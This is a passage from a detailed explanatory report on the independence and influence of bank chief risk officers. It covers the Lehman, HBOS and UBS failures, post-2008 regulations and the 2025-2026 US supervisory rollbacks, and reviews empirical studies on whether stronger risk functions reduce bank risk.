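The comparison also has serious weaknesses. The supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged which had good practices, and that can make any successful firm look well run. The sample was small, at eleven firms, and the review measured performance only to the end of 2007. Lehman didn't report its first quarterly loss as a public company until June 2008, so a ranking by losses to the end of 2007 could easily have placed it among the better firms. The Group's findings on corporate lending do fit Lehman, however. Several firms that cut back on loans to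 heavily indebted companies as lending standards worsened avoided significant trouble.

### Which causes could independence have cured?

Of these causes, independence most directly addresses removal by the people being checked. If HBOS's board had needed to approve Moore's departure, the directors could have heard both sides first. They might still have approved it, given that former directors later contradicted Moore. At Lehman, rules protecting risk officers would not have covered Gelband, who ran a business division.

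Low status is harder to fix. A bank can give its CRO a seat on the executive committee and a direct line to the board, but neither helps much if the directors can't judge what they hear. The FCA and PRA concluded that HBOS's board lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking. The Commission was harsher, calling the way the board worked "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted in the blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2013). HBOS could, however, have stopped filling the top risk job with people who hoped to return to the business and so had a reason not to make enemies there.

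Independence could also have stopped Lehman's limits from changing along with the business, if it had included real control over them. Valukas couldn't tell whether Lehman's executives presented the firm-wide limit to the board for approval or just for information. If the board alone had been able to change the limit or the formula behind it, and the CRO had presented the case directly, directors would at least have learned that Antoncic wanted a lower limit.

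The size of the limit may have mattered less than whether anyone could enforce it. Antoncic's $2.6 or $2.7 billion would still have been an increase of 13% to 17% on the previous year. By June 2007 Lehman was almost at $3.3 billion without Archstone, so a CRO with a veto could have blocked the deal even under the higher limit. A CRO who could only escalate would have needed the board's support, and every director told Valukas they had agreed with the growth strategy at the time. Directors generally said they would have liked more information about significant, long-lasting breaches, but would not necessarily have acted on it.

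Independence could have solved some of the problems caused by relying on other people's data and models, but not all of them. Lehman's risk limit depended on a revenue forecast from executives who wanted room to grow, and an independent risk function could have insisted on using its own forecast. UBS's risk staff did their own calculations but took a crucial input from the rating agencies, so independence from the traders gave them no protection against a mistake by Moody's or Standard & Poor's. They needed people who could analyse the mortgages inside a CDO, and enough time and data to do it. A secure budget might have helped provide these, if the head of risk had known to ask for them.

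Making risk officers independent cannot correct a sincere error that everyone shares. At most, someone whose bonus does not depend on the answer is a little more likely to notice the mistake.

### Were risk officers as wrong as everyone else?

If risk officers mostly made the same mistakes as the bankers, their lack of independence wouldn't explain much, because an independent officer would have approved the same positions. The idea that they shared the bankers' mistakes fits UBS well and also fits parts of the Lehman case. Lehman's risk staff kept running stress tests that left out the firm's riskiest assets, and they also left Archstone out of its risk figures.

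At Lehman, emails from November 2006 record the argument over the firm-wide limit, long before anyone knew how the strategy would turn out. Antoncic, the CRO, also opposed many of the corporate loans and thought the total was getting too large. She recalled telling Steven Berkenfeld, who headed the committee that approved individual loans, that he could like one deal or another but not all of them at once. A CRO is supposed to notice that kind of problem. Antoncic gave her account of the conversation after the bankruptcy, but other executives expressed the same alarm about how fast the loans were accumulating in emails from the spring of 2007.

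Some of those executives worked in the first line. Gelband and Kirk both opposed several of the loans, so Lehman didn't need an independent second line to hear objections. But Fuld had a reason to discount Gelband's objections. Gelband's division carried the loans on its balance sheet and received credit for only half of the income, while the investment banking division got the other half and bore none of the risk. Fuld told Valukas that he saw the complaints as an "intramural P+L grab", meaning a fight between divisions over profit and loss.

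A CRO's objection shouldn't invite that suspicion, because the CRO's division has no share of the income to defend. This is an advantage of a separate risk function, but Fuld and his colleagues also overruled Antoncic when she raised similar objections.

The HBOS case is harder to judge because Moore's claim to have foreseen a threat to financial stability comes from evidence written after the bank had failed, when both he and his former colleagues had reputations to protect. The FSA's 2004 finding supports what he said about the risk function's lack of influence, but not his claim to have foreseen the threat.

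These cases are also a biased sample, because official inquiries examine banks that failed and so hear from risk officers whose warnings came true. An officer who warned of disaster in 2004 at a bank that came through 2008 comfortably would have had no reason to testify to Parliament, and may have been wrong. Statistical studies that compare risk functions across many banks are less prone to this bias.

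The Senior Supervisors Group identified firms that had spotted the danger in subprime mortgages by mid-2006, including some that avoided the worst losses. UBS's mistake was common, but a well-run firm could have avoided it. The Group also found that some firms had recognised the additional risks and accepted them anyway. Better models wouldn't have changed those firms' decisions, and an independent CRO could have changed them only with the power to say no or a board willing to listen.

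## What did the reforms after 2008 require, and who enforces them?

Most of the main rules written after the crisis protect the CRO's position, but none obliges a bank to give its CRO a veto. Large banks must let the CRO report to the board as well as to the chief executive, and in the EU and at large American national banks, the chief executive needs the board's approval to fire the CRO. Supervisors enforce the rules by examining banks, rating them and ordering them to fix weaknesses. Since late 2025, American supervisors have been loosening enforcement, and one has proposed exempting most large banks from the strictest rules.

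### The main rules and the banks they cover

Britain moved first, in November 2009, when the Walker Review, an inquiry into bank boards that Sir David Walker led for the government, recommended that a bank's CRO be completely independent of the business units and report to a risk committee of the board. The EU put some similar duties into law in a 2013 directive on banks' capital and governance, and the Basel Committee set out similar duties for banks worldwide in its 2015 governance principles.

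The United States has two main sets of rules because a large American bank usually belongs to a holding company. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company and applies Regulation YY, while the OCC supervises the national bank inside it. From 2010 the OCC informally told large banks that it expected more of their risk management, and in 2014 it turned those expectations into written guidelines, known as the heightened standards (OCC, 2025).

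| Rules | Banks covered now | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Review (UK, 2009) | British banks and other big financial firms | Recommendations, which regulators later reflected in guidance |
| EU directive (2013) | All banks, in proportion to size and complexity | National law in each member state |
| Regulation YY (US, 2014) | Holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, with more duties from $100 billion | Binding regulation |
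| Heightened standards (US, 2014) | National banks with at least $50 billion, 38 banks in late 2025 | Guidelines backed by a statute |
| Basel Committee principles (2015) | Mainly large and internationally active banks | International standard with no direct legal force |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK, 2016) | All British banks | Law, with penalties for individuals |

The OCC's heightened standards (2023) describe the three lines in the most detail, calling them front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The first line includes units that earn revenue or cut costs, but usually not the legal department.

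### Hiring and firing

Under the EU directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who oversee management. A 2024 revision extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. In the US, the heightened standards give the board or its risk committee the final say on appointing and removing the CRO, but Regulation YY has no such rule.

In the earlier example of a losing bet, the risk officer approved the bet because refusing carried a 10% chance of losing a job worth $2 million, while approving carried only a 5% chance. If the need for board approval cuts the chance of losing the job for refusing to below 5%, refusing has the lower expected cost for the officer.

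Under the Basel Committee's principles, a bank that removes its CRO should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, which adds some outside scrutiny. That discussion would have been difficult at HBOS, where Paul Moore and the bank gave opposite accounts of why he left.

### Reporting lines and the duty to escalate

Under Regulation YY of the Code of Federal Regulations, the CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The risk committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its decisions and review regular reports from the CRO. At least one member must have experience of managing risk (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Such experience would have helped at HBOS, whose directors knew too little about banking, but one experienced member can easily be outvoted. A foreign bank's US operations need their own CRO, who works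 in the US and reports to both a US risk committee and the bank's global CRO.

The heightened standards place the CRO one level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board. That excludes a reporting line through the chief financial officer, which the Walker Review would have accepted. The standards also bar front-line executives from overseeing a risk unit, and the Basel Committee advises against giving the CRO a second job that earns revenue. David Goldfarb's role at Lehman, where his title included risk while he ran the firm's principal investing, would have conflicted with both.

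The most unusual duty in the heightened standards requires risk management to tell the board about significant cases where its view of a risk differs from the chief executive's, and about those where the chief executive isn't following the bank's own risk rules. Because escalating these cases is a duty and not just a right, the CRO isn't free to keep quiet and can tell the chief executive that the rules require it.

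Had the heightened standards applied to Lehman in 2006, Madelyn Antoncic would have had to tell the directors about her dispute with the executives over the firm-wide limit. But neither the standards nor Regulation YY existed then, and the OCC didn't supervise Lehman.

Under the heightened standards, Lehman's board would probably also have heard sooner that the bank was over its limit. The standards call for a report to the board at least quarterly on whether the bank is within its risk appetite. They also require each bank to write a procedure for telling the board and the OCC about breaches, and to set consequences for breaches. Each bank sets its own deadlines, so a poorly run bank can write a weak procedure.

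### Pay, budgets and data

The EU has the most specific rules on pay. Banks there must pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, whatever the results of the business they check. This rules out the bonus in the earlier example, which was 1% of the desk's gains. Regulation YY only requires pay to be "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks". That should also rule out the 1% bonus, but it is less clear than the EU rule about a bonus linked to the whole bank's profit.

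Under the heightened standards, the board or its risk committee approves the CRO's pay each year. The bank must also consider problems raised by risk managers and auditors when it sets front-line pay. A desk head who ignores an audit finding for a year should lose some bonus, which gives the auditors some influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

The reforms protect the CRO's budget less than the CRO's job. The Basel Committee recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the budget. The OCC tells risk management to maintain the staff it needs, but doesn't say who decides how many it needs. A chief executive who can't fire the CRO may therefore still be able to refuse a request for more analysts.

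The heightened standards require data systems that can add up the bank's risks and report them promptly, both in normal times and in a crisis. The Basel Committee published separate principles on this in 2013, because many banks in 2008 couldn't quickly work out their total exposure to a failing firm. Good systems wouldn't have helped with Archstone, though, because Lehman's risk staff had the figures and chose to leave them out.

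### Vetoes, and decisions made too early

European Banking Authority guidelines allow a bank to give its head of risk a veto over decisions made below the board. A bank that does should spell out what the veto covers and how the business can appeal. The heightened standards instead rely on the board, which should "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management decisions that could endanger the bank or take it beyond its risk appetite.

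The OCC does try to bring the risk function in earlier. Risk managers contribute to the bank's strategic plan, which must look at least three years ahead. Front line units and risk managers must consider the bank's limits when they evaluate new products and acquisitions. At a bank that followed this rule, someone would have had to compare a purchase like Archstone with the limit before the deal, instead of almost three months afterwards. But the rule doesn't forbid the board to raise the limit to fit the deal.

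### Protection for internal auditors

Internal audit has similar protections, with the audit committee in place of the risk committee. Under the heightened standards, the chief auditor is one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the audit committee, which must approve the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay. Auditors must be independent of both the risk function and the front line.

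Auditors must also report the root cause of any serious problem, and judge whether the front line and the risk managers found and fixed it in good time. At least once a year, internal audit, an outside firm or both must independently assess the whole risk framework. Even a good audit depends on managers to act on it, and Lehman's managers were slow to act on the draft audit report of February 2007.

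### Making the CRO personally accountable

In March 2016, Britain also made CROs personally accountable to regulators through the Senior Managers Regime, which the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended after the HBOS collapse. Regulators must approve each bank's CRO in advance, and the bank must file a statement of what the CRO is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the CRO for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators have to prove the failure, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make senior managers prove their innocence.

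The regime also makes a named director, usually the chair of the risk committee, responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. This helps because a chief executive who wants to cut the risk budget now has to deal with someone who could be punished for allowing it.

How much the threat changes a CRO's decision depends on how often regulators carry it out. In the earlier example of the losing bet, refusing carries a 10% chance of dismissal, an expected cost of $200,000. Suppose that after a loss the regulator might also ban the officer from senior jobs, at a cost of another $4 million. If a ban always followed a loss, approving would cost 5% × $6 million, or $300,000, and the officer would refuse. If a ban followed one loss in four, approving would cost 5% × $3 million, or $150,000, and the officer would still approve. Regulators would have to impose a ban after at least half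 of such losses to change the decision.

Penalties have been rare, and some have been small. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a botched move to a new IT system. The regime may work more by encouraging CROs to keep records, since a CRO who might later have to show reasonable steps has a strong reason to put objections in writing. But personal liability also adds to the incentive to refuse risks worth taking.

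### What gives the rules force

Supervisors do most of this work in private. At a large American bank, examiners read board papers, interview risk staff and test samples of decisions throughout the year. When they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal demand that the bank fix it. The Federal Reserve can also issue a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention", and the public doesn't normally see either kind.

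Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, both overall and on six components known as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A weak risk function lowers the management rating. Poor ratings can stop a bank from buying competitors or entering new businesses, and they raise its deposit insurance premiums, so even executives who don't care about risk management have a reason to care about the rating.

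If a bank doesn't fix a problem, or the problem is serious enough, the supervisor can issue a public enforcement order under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. The bank also had to get the OCC's agreement before making significant acquisitions. Among other things, the OCC found that Citibank had not set up the effective front-line units and independent risk management that the heightened standards require.

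A second enforcement route applies only to the heightened standards. Under section 39 of the same Act, the OCC can ask a bank that falls short of them to submit a plan, and can issue an order if the bank doesn't submit or follow one.

In the eurozone, the European Central Bank directly supervises the biggest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. It scores each bank's governance every year, and a bad score can lead it to demand more capital. A weak risk function can therefore cost shareholders money before anything has gone wrong.

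### The OCC's plan to exempt most large banks

On 23 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2025), this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. Some of those banks share an owner, so the number of banking groups would fall from 31 to 5. The OCC first considered $500 billion, then chose $700 billion to match a new capital rule for the biggest banks. It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances".

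The OCC argues that its standards are too prescriptive for all but the largest banks. It thinks boards should spend less time approving frameworks and talent programmes and more on strategy and the bank's main risks. It also thinks the exempted banks could design arrangements that suit them, including new technology for spotting risks. It still expects these banks to manage risk well, but its examiners would stop comparing their governance with a detailed standard.

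Under the exemption, federal rules would no longer require the board of a national bank with $300 billion in assets to approve the CRO's removal, or require that the board be told about disagreements with the chief executive. The holding company's CRO would still report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, because Regulation YY would still apply. Many banks would probably keep the two board requirements voluntarily at first. The exemption would matter most at a bank whose chief executive wanted to drop them.

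The proposal also contains more than 30 questions about further changes. One is whether to rescind the standards and perhaps reissue them as guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) explains that examiners can't issue an MRA or base an enforcement action on a bank's departure from guidance. Another question is whether boards may rely on risk assessments from front-line units, in addition to those from risk managers and auditors. If the OCC allowed this, directors could judge a trade using an analysis by the people who wanted to make it. However, agencies often ask about changes they never make.

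The $50 billion threshold still stood in mid-November 2026. The OCC's bulletins up to 13 November covered subjects from stablecoins to a supervisory framework for superintelligence, but included no final rule on the heightened standards. On 18 November Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and head of the OCC, promised to "double down" on reforming supervision. He named three rulemaking priorities, which were capital requirements, money laundering and lending to local communities (Newsroom America, *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation*, 2026). The delay doesn't mean the OCC has changed its mind, since in the spring it scrapped a related set of guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis (OCC list of final rules, 2026).

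The standards have already become harder to enforce, even at the banks they still cover. The OCC (2014) called them "enforceable". Under a revised enforcement manual that the OCC (2026) released in August, falling short of these and related safety standards is not a violation of law for the purposes of a section 8 order. The OCC would now have to show that the shortfall was itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term it redefined on the same day.

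### A higher bar for formal criticism

The new definition comes from a joint rule by the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve wasn't part of the rule, but it gave its examiners similar instructions in October 2025 and revised them in April 2026. Both versions let examiners criticize practices that have already done serious harm. The table lists what examiners need to show when the harm hasn't happened yet.

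| Action | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| MRA | The practice departs from prudent standards and "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm | "Significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances |
| Enforcement order for unsafe practices | The practice departs from prudent standards and is "likely" to cause material financial harm | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances |

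For the OCC and FDIC, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts, and examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for a violation of banking law. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) says that "likely" means more than merely possible. The Federal Reserve's supervision chiefs define "abnormal" as substantially higher than normal or significant in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026).

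These tests suit a bad loan portfolio better than a weak risk function. Suppose a bank's CRO has so little influence that the bank runs an extra 5% chance each year of a crippling loss. The chance of at least one such loss is 14% over three years, and it doesn't pass 50% until the fourteenth year. The OCC's definition covers harm that is likely if a practice continues, but it sets no time limit, so an examiner could call this harm likely when looking fourteen years ahead but not three. Nobody would actually know the 5% figure either, so the bank's lawyers could dispute any estimate the examiner used.

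In December 2004, the FSA found that the risk function at HBOS, a highly profitable British bank, lacked influence. An American examiner who made the same finding today might struggle to show that material harm was reasonably foreseeable, and could then make only a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on an observation or show it to the board, so directors might never hear that their supervisor thought the risk function was weak. OCC examiners may not ask for a plan or track whether the bank responded.

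The OCC and FDIC have softened the rule for big banks. The riskier or more complex a bank is, the less harm it takes to count as material and the more prudence is expected. Examiners could therefore criticise a weak risk function at a large bank when they couldn't at a small one. That should help most at the eight banks that would remain under the heightened standards anyway.

The Federal Reserve's principles reduce the weight of governance in other ways. Examiners will no longer give the management rating more weight than the other components when they decide a bank's overall rating. They should also stop making "horizontal reviews", which compare the same practice across several banks, unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. The Senior Supervisors Group used this kind of comparison to find out what distinguished the firms that cut their subprime exposure early,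 though such comparisons would be more useful before a crisis than after one.

### Should supervisors rely on internal auditors?

Under the new principles, Federal Reserve examiners should accept internal audit's confirmation that a bank has fixed a problem, instead of repeating the tests, if they find audit's work satisfactory. They can still run their own tests if the audit function is ineffective or missing, or hasn't checked the fix. They shouldn't keep a matter requiring attention (MRA) open to see whether the fix lasts, but should issue a new MRA if it doesn't.

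Supporters of the changes have a reasonable complaint about earlier supervision. Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, told Congress in 2023 that it had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" instead of banks' financial condition. Silicon Valley Bank had recently failed after its supervisors issued many warnings. Checking committee minutes takes time that examiners could use to work out what a bank would lose if interest rates rose. UBS could have passed any paperwork test in 2006, even though its models wrongly showed almost no risk in super-senior CDOs.

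Gould made a broader case to Congress in June 2026, saying that after 2008 Washington had too often "sought to eliminate rather than manage risks" and had driven financial activity out of the regulated banks (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities*, 2026). By December he was crediting the OCC's changes with freeing an estimated $64 billion in capital (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule*, 2026). That figure combines several changes affecting community banks, including changes to capital rules, so it isn't an estimate of what large banks save on risk governance.

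*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, a Risk.net article, reports warnings from regulators and risk professionals that supervision could depend too much on internal audit while regulatory agencies cut their own staff. Business units may then put more pressure on audit teams.

The worry makes sense given the auditors' incentives. When an examiner was going to repeat the tests anyway, a business head gained little by persuading an auditor to sign off early, and an auditor under pressure could point out that the examiner would find the problem. If the auditor's approval is enough to close an MRA, the business head has much more to gain from it, and the auditor loses a good excuse to refuse. Auditors can resist this pressure if the audit committee controls the chief auditor's job and pay. But that protection comes from the heightened standards, which would no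 longer apply to 30 of the 38 covered banks under the OCC's proposal. Those 30 banks would still have to follow the OCC's more general safety standards, which include internal audit.

Federal Reserve examiners must be satisfied with a bank's internal audit function before relying on it, which is a partial safeguard. But it is difficult to judge auditors without repeating any of their work, because an audit report on a cosmetic repair can look much like one on a real repair. Occasional surprise retests would catch some cosmetic repairs with a fraction of the effort of the old approach, but the principles rule out duplicate testing wherever internal audit has confirmed the fix and examiners consider the audit function effective.

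One change could strengthen the second and third lines. If a bank finds a weakness itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair, the Federal Reserve will normally treat it as an observation instead of an MRA. A risk officer can now tell a reluctant business head that admitting a problem early will keep it off the formal record. This argument works only if the business head believes examiners would otherwise find the problem, and examiners will have fewer chances to find problems. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September Gould also announced limits on how many days OCC examiners may spend at banks.

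Together, the changes could also leave a gap in supervision. Federal Reserve examiners should rely on the OCC's examinations of a national bank whenever they reasonably can. If the OCC finalises its proposal, its examiners will no longer assess governance at a $300 billion bank against a detailed standard. Each agency could then assume that the other would notice if the bank's risk function were too weak to challenge anyone, and the bank's chief auditor might be the only person still checking.

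## Do banks with stronger risk functions take less risk?

Banks with stronger risk functions tend to lose less on bad days, and they did better in the 2008 crisis. It is hard to tell how much of this the risk function caused. The best causal evidence comes from a single European bank, where requiring a risk manager's approval cut mortgage defaults by more than half. Merely having a CRO doesn't seem to make a bank safer, and one study found that banks used more risky derivatives after appointing one.

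### Scoring a risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They went through the companies' filings from 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things for each year:

- whether the company had a CRO, or an equivalent such as a chief credit officer with a company-wide remit
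- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the risk committee met more often than the average for all the companies

They left out shares and options because a CRO with a lot of them might have less reason to restrain risk.

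They then combined the six measures into one risk management index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures as much as possible of the variation between companies. The method sets the weights, giving more to measures that tend to go together, but the weights don't reflect how much each measure reduces risk. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Citigroup 0.48.

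The pay measure is partly guesswork. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, who included the CRO in about 20% of cases. In most other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the lowest-paid of the five. The index also omits who can fire the CRO and whether the CRO can veto a trade, so it measures the CRO's standing better than their independence.

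### Did higher-scoring banks lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of risk is tail risk, which they define as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. The fall on those days averaged 4.7%.

Banks whose risk functions scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored 0.28 higher, or about one standard deviation, had roughly 11% less tail risk, an annual share return about 9 percentage points higher, and fewer bad loans. The results were similar when the researchers added ten investment banks and other financial firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The researchers warn against relying on the exact sizes of these differences, because banks with high and low scores may have differed in other ways.

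The link with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010. A score one standard deviation higher went with 5% less tail risk the next year, or 13% less when comparing each bank only with itself over time. At an average bank, a 13% reduction means losing 4.1% on the worst days instead of 4.7%. Higher-scoring banks also earned more on their assets throughout the period, but their share returns were better only in the crisis.

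In the 2010 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that high-scoring banks held fewer private mortgage-backed securities during the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. Neither result was statistically significant in the later version, which accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of both. Keeping the bank out of mortgage securities is the most obvious way a risk function could have helped in 2008, so the lack of a significant result there makes the crisis results harder to explain.

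The board may also have mattered more than the CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into its CRO and risk committee parts. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active risk committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid CRO. When they compared each bank with itself over the full period, neither part had a significant effect on its own.

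### Do cautious banks choose strong risk functions?

A cautious board might hire a powerful CRO and also avoid risky loans. The bank would then have a strong risk function and low risk even if the CRO achieved nothing. A bank planning to take more risk might strengthen its risk function first, which would make a useful CRO look harmful.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both patterns after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Banks with above-average tail risk in 1998 had lower risk-function scores over the next eleven years and raised them no faster than other banks. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those the crisis hit hardest should have strengthened their risk functions the most. The results instead suggest that a lasting culture shapes both a bank's risks and its risk function, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the risk function itself.

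Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a culture that never changes, but not for a board that is alarmed by a bad year and then hires a stronger CRO and sells risky assets at the same time.

To separate these, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score in later years from how much the other banks in its size group had raised their scores between 1998 and 2000. Those increases shouldn't directly affect the bank's own tail risk years later, so a link between the predicted score and tail risk suggests that the risk function made a difference.

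Higher predicted scores went with lower tail risk, but the evidence was weaker. If there were no effect, chance would produce a result this strong between 5% and 10% of the time. The method also assumes that no other influence on later risk changed differently across the size groups. That is doubtful, because a 1999 law removed some limits on what banks could do, and this probably mattered most to the biggest banks. The analysis does control for size directly, which helps.

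Ellul and Yerramilli also run a test that uses each bank's earlier history. It gives an effect more than four times as large as comparing each bank with itself over time. This implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index lowers tail risk by more than half its average, which is hard to believe. They conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole relationship.

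A bank's financial health could also affect how well it manages risk. *Risk Management in Financial Institutions*, a study of how American institutions use derivatives to protect themselves, found that those with more net worth hedge more. It also found that institutions hit by falling house prices cut their hedging compared with similar ones. Weak risk management can therefore result from losses as well as cause them.

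### Does it matter whether the CRO reports to the board?

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, directly tested whether the CRO's reporting line was related to bank performance. They compared American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, using data on each bank's governance in 2006. They had basic data on 372 banks but knew the CRO's reporting line at only 85.

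Banks whose CRO reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Over the same period, the average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value.

However, only seven of the banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six had lost 90% of its value instead of 30%, the group's average return would have been 10 points lower. The researchers also used the same 85 banks to estimate the effects of more than a dozen other characteristics. A gap of 52 points is far too large to attribute to a reporting line. The seven banks probably differed from the six in other ways, which Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to rule out.

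To check whether the result just reflected a persistent culture, they controlled for how badly each bank had done in 1998, and the gap between the two reporting lines got slightly larger. They found a similar pattern in banks' return on equity, so the result doesn't depend only on share prices.

Share returns did not differ significantly between banks with a CRO on the executive board and those without. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimate for the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting a year with returns about 5 points higher, so a committee had to meet about seven times a year before the net association was positive. The average committee met four times a year.

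Financial expertise on the board didn't help either. Banks with more directors from banking or insurance had lower returns in some tests and no better returns in the rest. This casts some doubt on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which counts one experienced director on the risk committee as a strength. But the two measures differ, and former bankers across the whole board may push for growth while one on the risk committee may ask better questions.

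Aebi and colleagues don't give separate results for CROs who reported to both the CEO and the board, so their study provides little evidence on whether the dual reporting line in Regulation YY works.

### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) came closest to an experiment, using about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers based on how much they lent and risk managers a fixed salary.

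A loan officer entered the applicant's details into a computer, which gave a rating from 1 (the safest) to 12. The rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value determined who decided. The loan officer could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones went to a risk manager, who could refuse them.

Until May 2009, only loans for more than 100% of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval. The bank then also required it for loans of between 90% and 100% of the value if the applicant was rated 6. An officer could still approve loans in that range for applicants rated 5.

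Under the new rule, borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often than those rated 5, even though defaults normally rise with the rating. In Berg's 2014 working version, 4.4% of borrowers rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those rated 6. There was no such drop before May 2009, when officers could approve both ratings. After accounting for the normal rise in defaults, Berg estimates that the risk manager's involvement cut the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds.

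He also compared loans that came under the approval rule in May 2009 with loans that the change didn't affect. The odds of default on the newly covered loans fell by almost 60% relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and the drop came suddenly around May, so a gradual economic recovery is an unlikely explanation.

Loan officers could have biased the comparison by changing the data to keep weak applicants away from the risk managers. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that officers paid for volume entered applications repeatedly to get them past a cut-off, and that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. In the risk manager study, Berg could see the numbers each officer had first entered. Using them to adjust for manipulation lowered the estimated effect only slightly, from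 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points in comparable calculations.

The risk managers turned down about 20% of the applications they saw. Suppose that 5 of every 100 applicants would have defaulted. If the 80 approved applicants default at half that rate, they account for 2 defaults, so the 20 rejected ones would have accounted for the other 3, a rate of 15%, or about 7.5% a year. The bank expected to lose roughly 31% of a loan of this kind when it defaulted, so the rejected loans would have cost it about 2.3% a year. That is more than the profit margin of about 1%, so refusing them saved the bank money.

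That calculation assumes the risk managers' refusals produced the whole effect. Some of it may have come from loan officers taking more care because they knew someone would check. Berg compares the risk manager to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate didn't know more than anyone else but had different incentives, and the prospect of facing one was enough to discourage weak proposals.

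The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so the risk managers weren't simply correcting beginners' mistakes. It was also similar for new and existing customers, which suggests that loan officers weren't just being lenient with people they knew. But neither test shows whether the risk managers were better at judging loans. The economist Bob DeYoung, discussing the study in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

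The risk managers worked in one city and had all the documents, but never spoke to the applicants. Distance from the business may do little harm when a decision depends mostly on documents, as a mortgage decision does, but it would probably matter more for a complicated trade.

### Do CROs encourage risky derivatives?

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) is much less favourable to CROs. It studied the derivatives held by large American banks (157 of them, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail*, 2017). Between 1995 and 2010, banks that appointed a CRO went on to use more of the new and complex derivatives that later did so much damage.

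The first of the two reasons they propose is that CROs had a different goal from the one regulators had in mind. Many banks created the job after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Experts hired to deal with a new law often exaggerate the danger of breaking it, because that makes them more important. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, CROs instead promised to comply while taking the bank as close to the limit as they could. Their training taught them to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says they saw a bank's safety cushion as a "margin for error" that "didn't serve shareholders".

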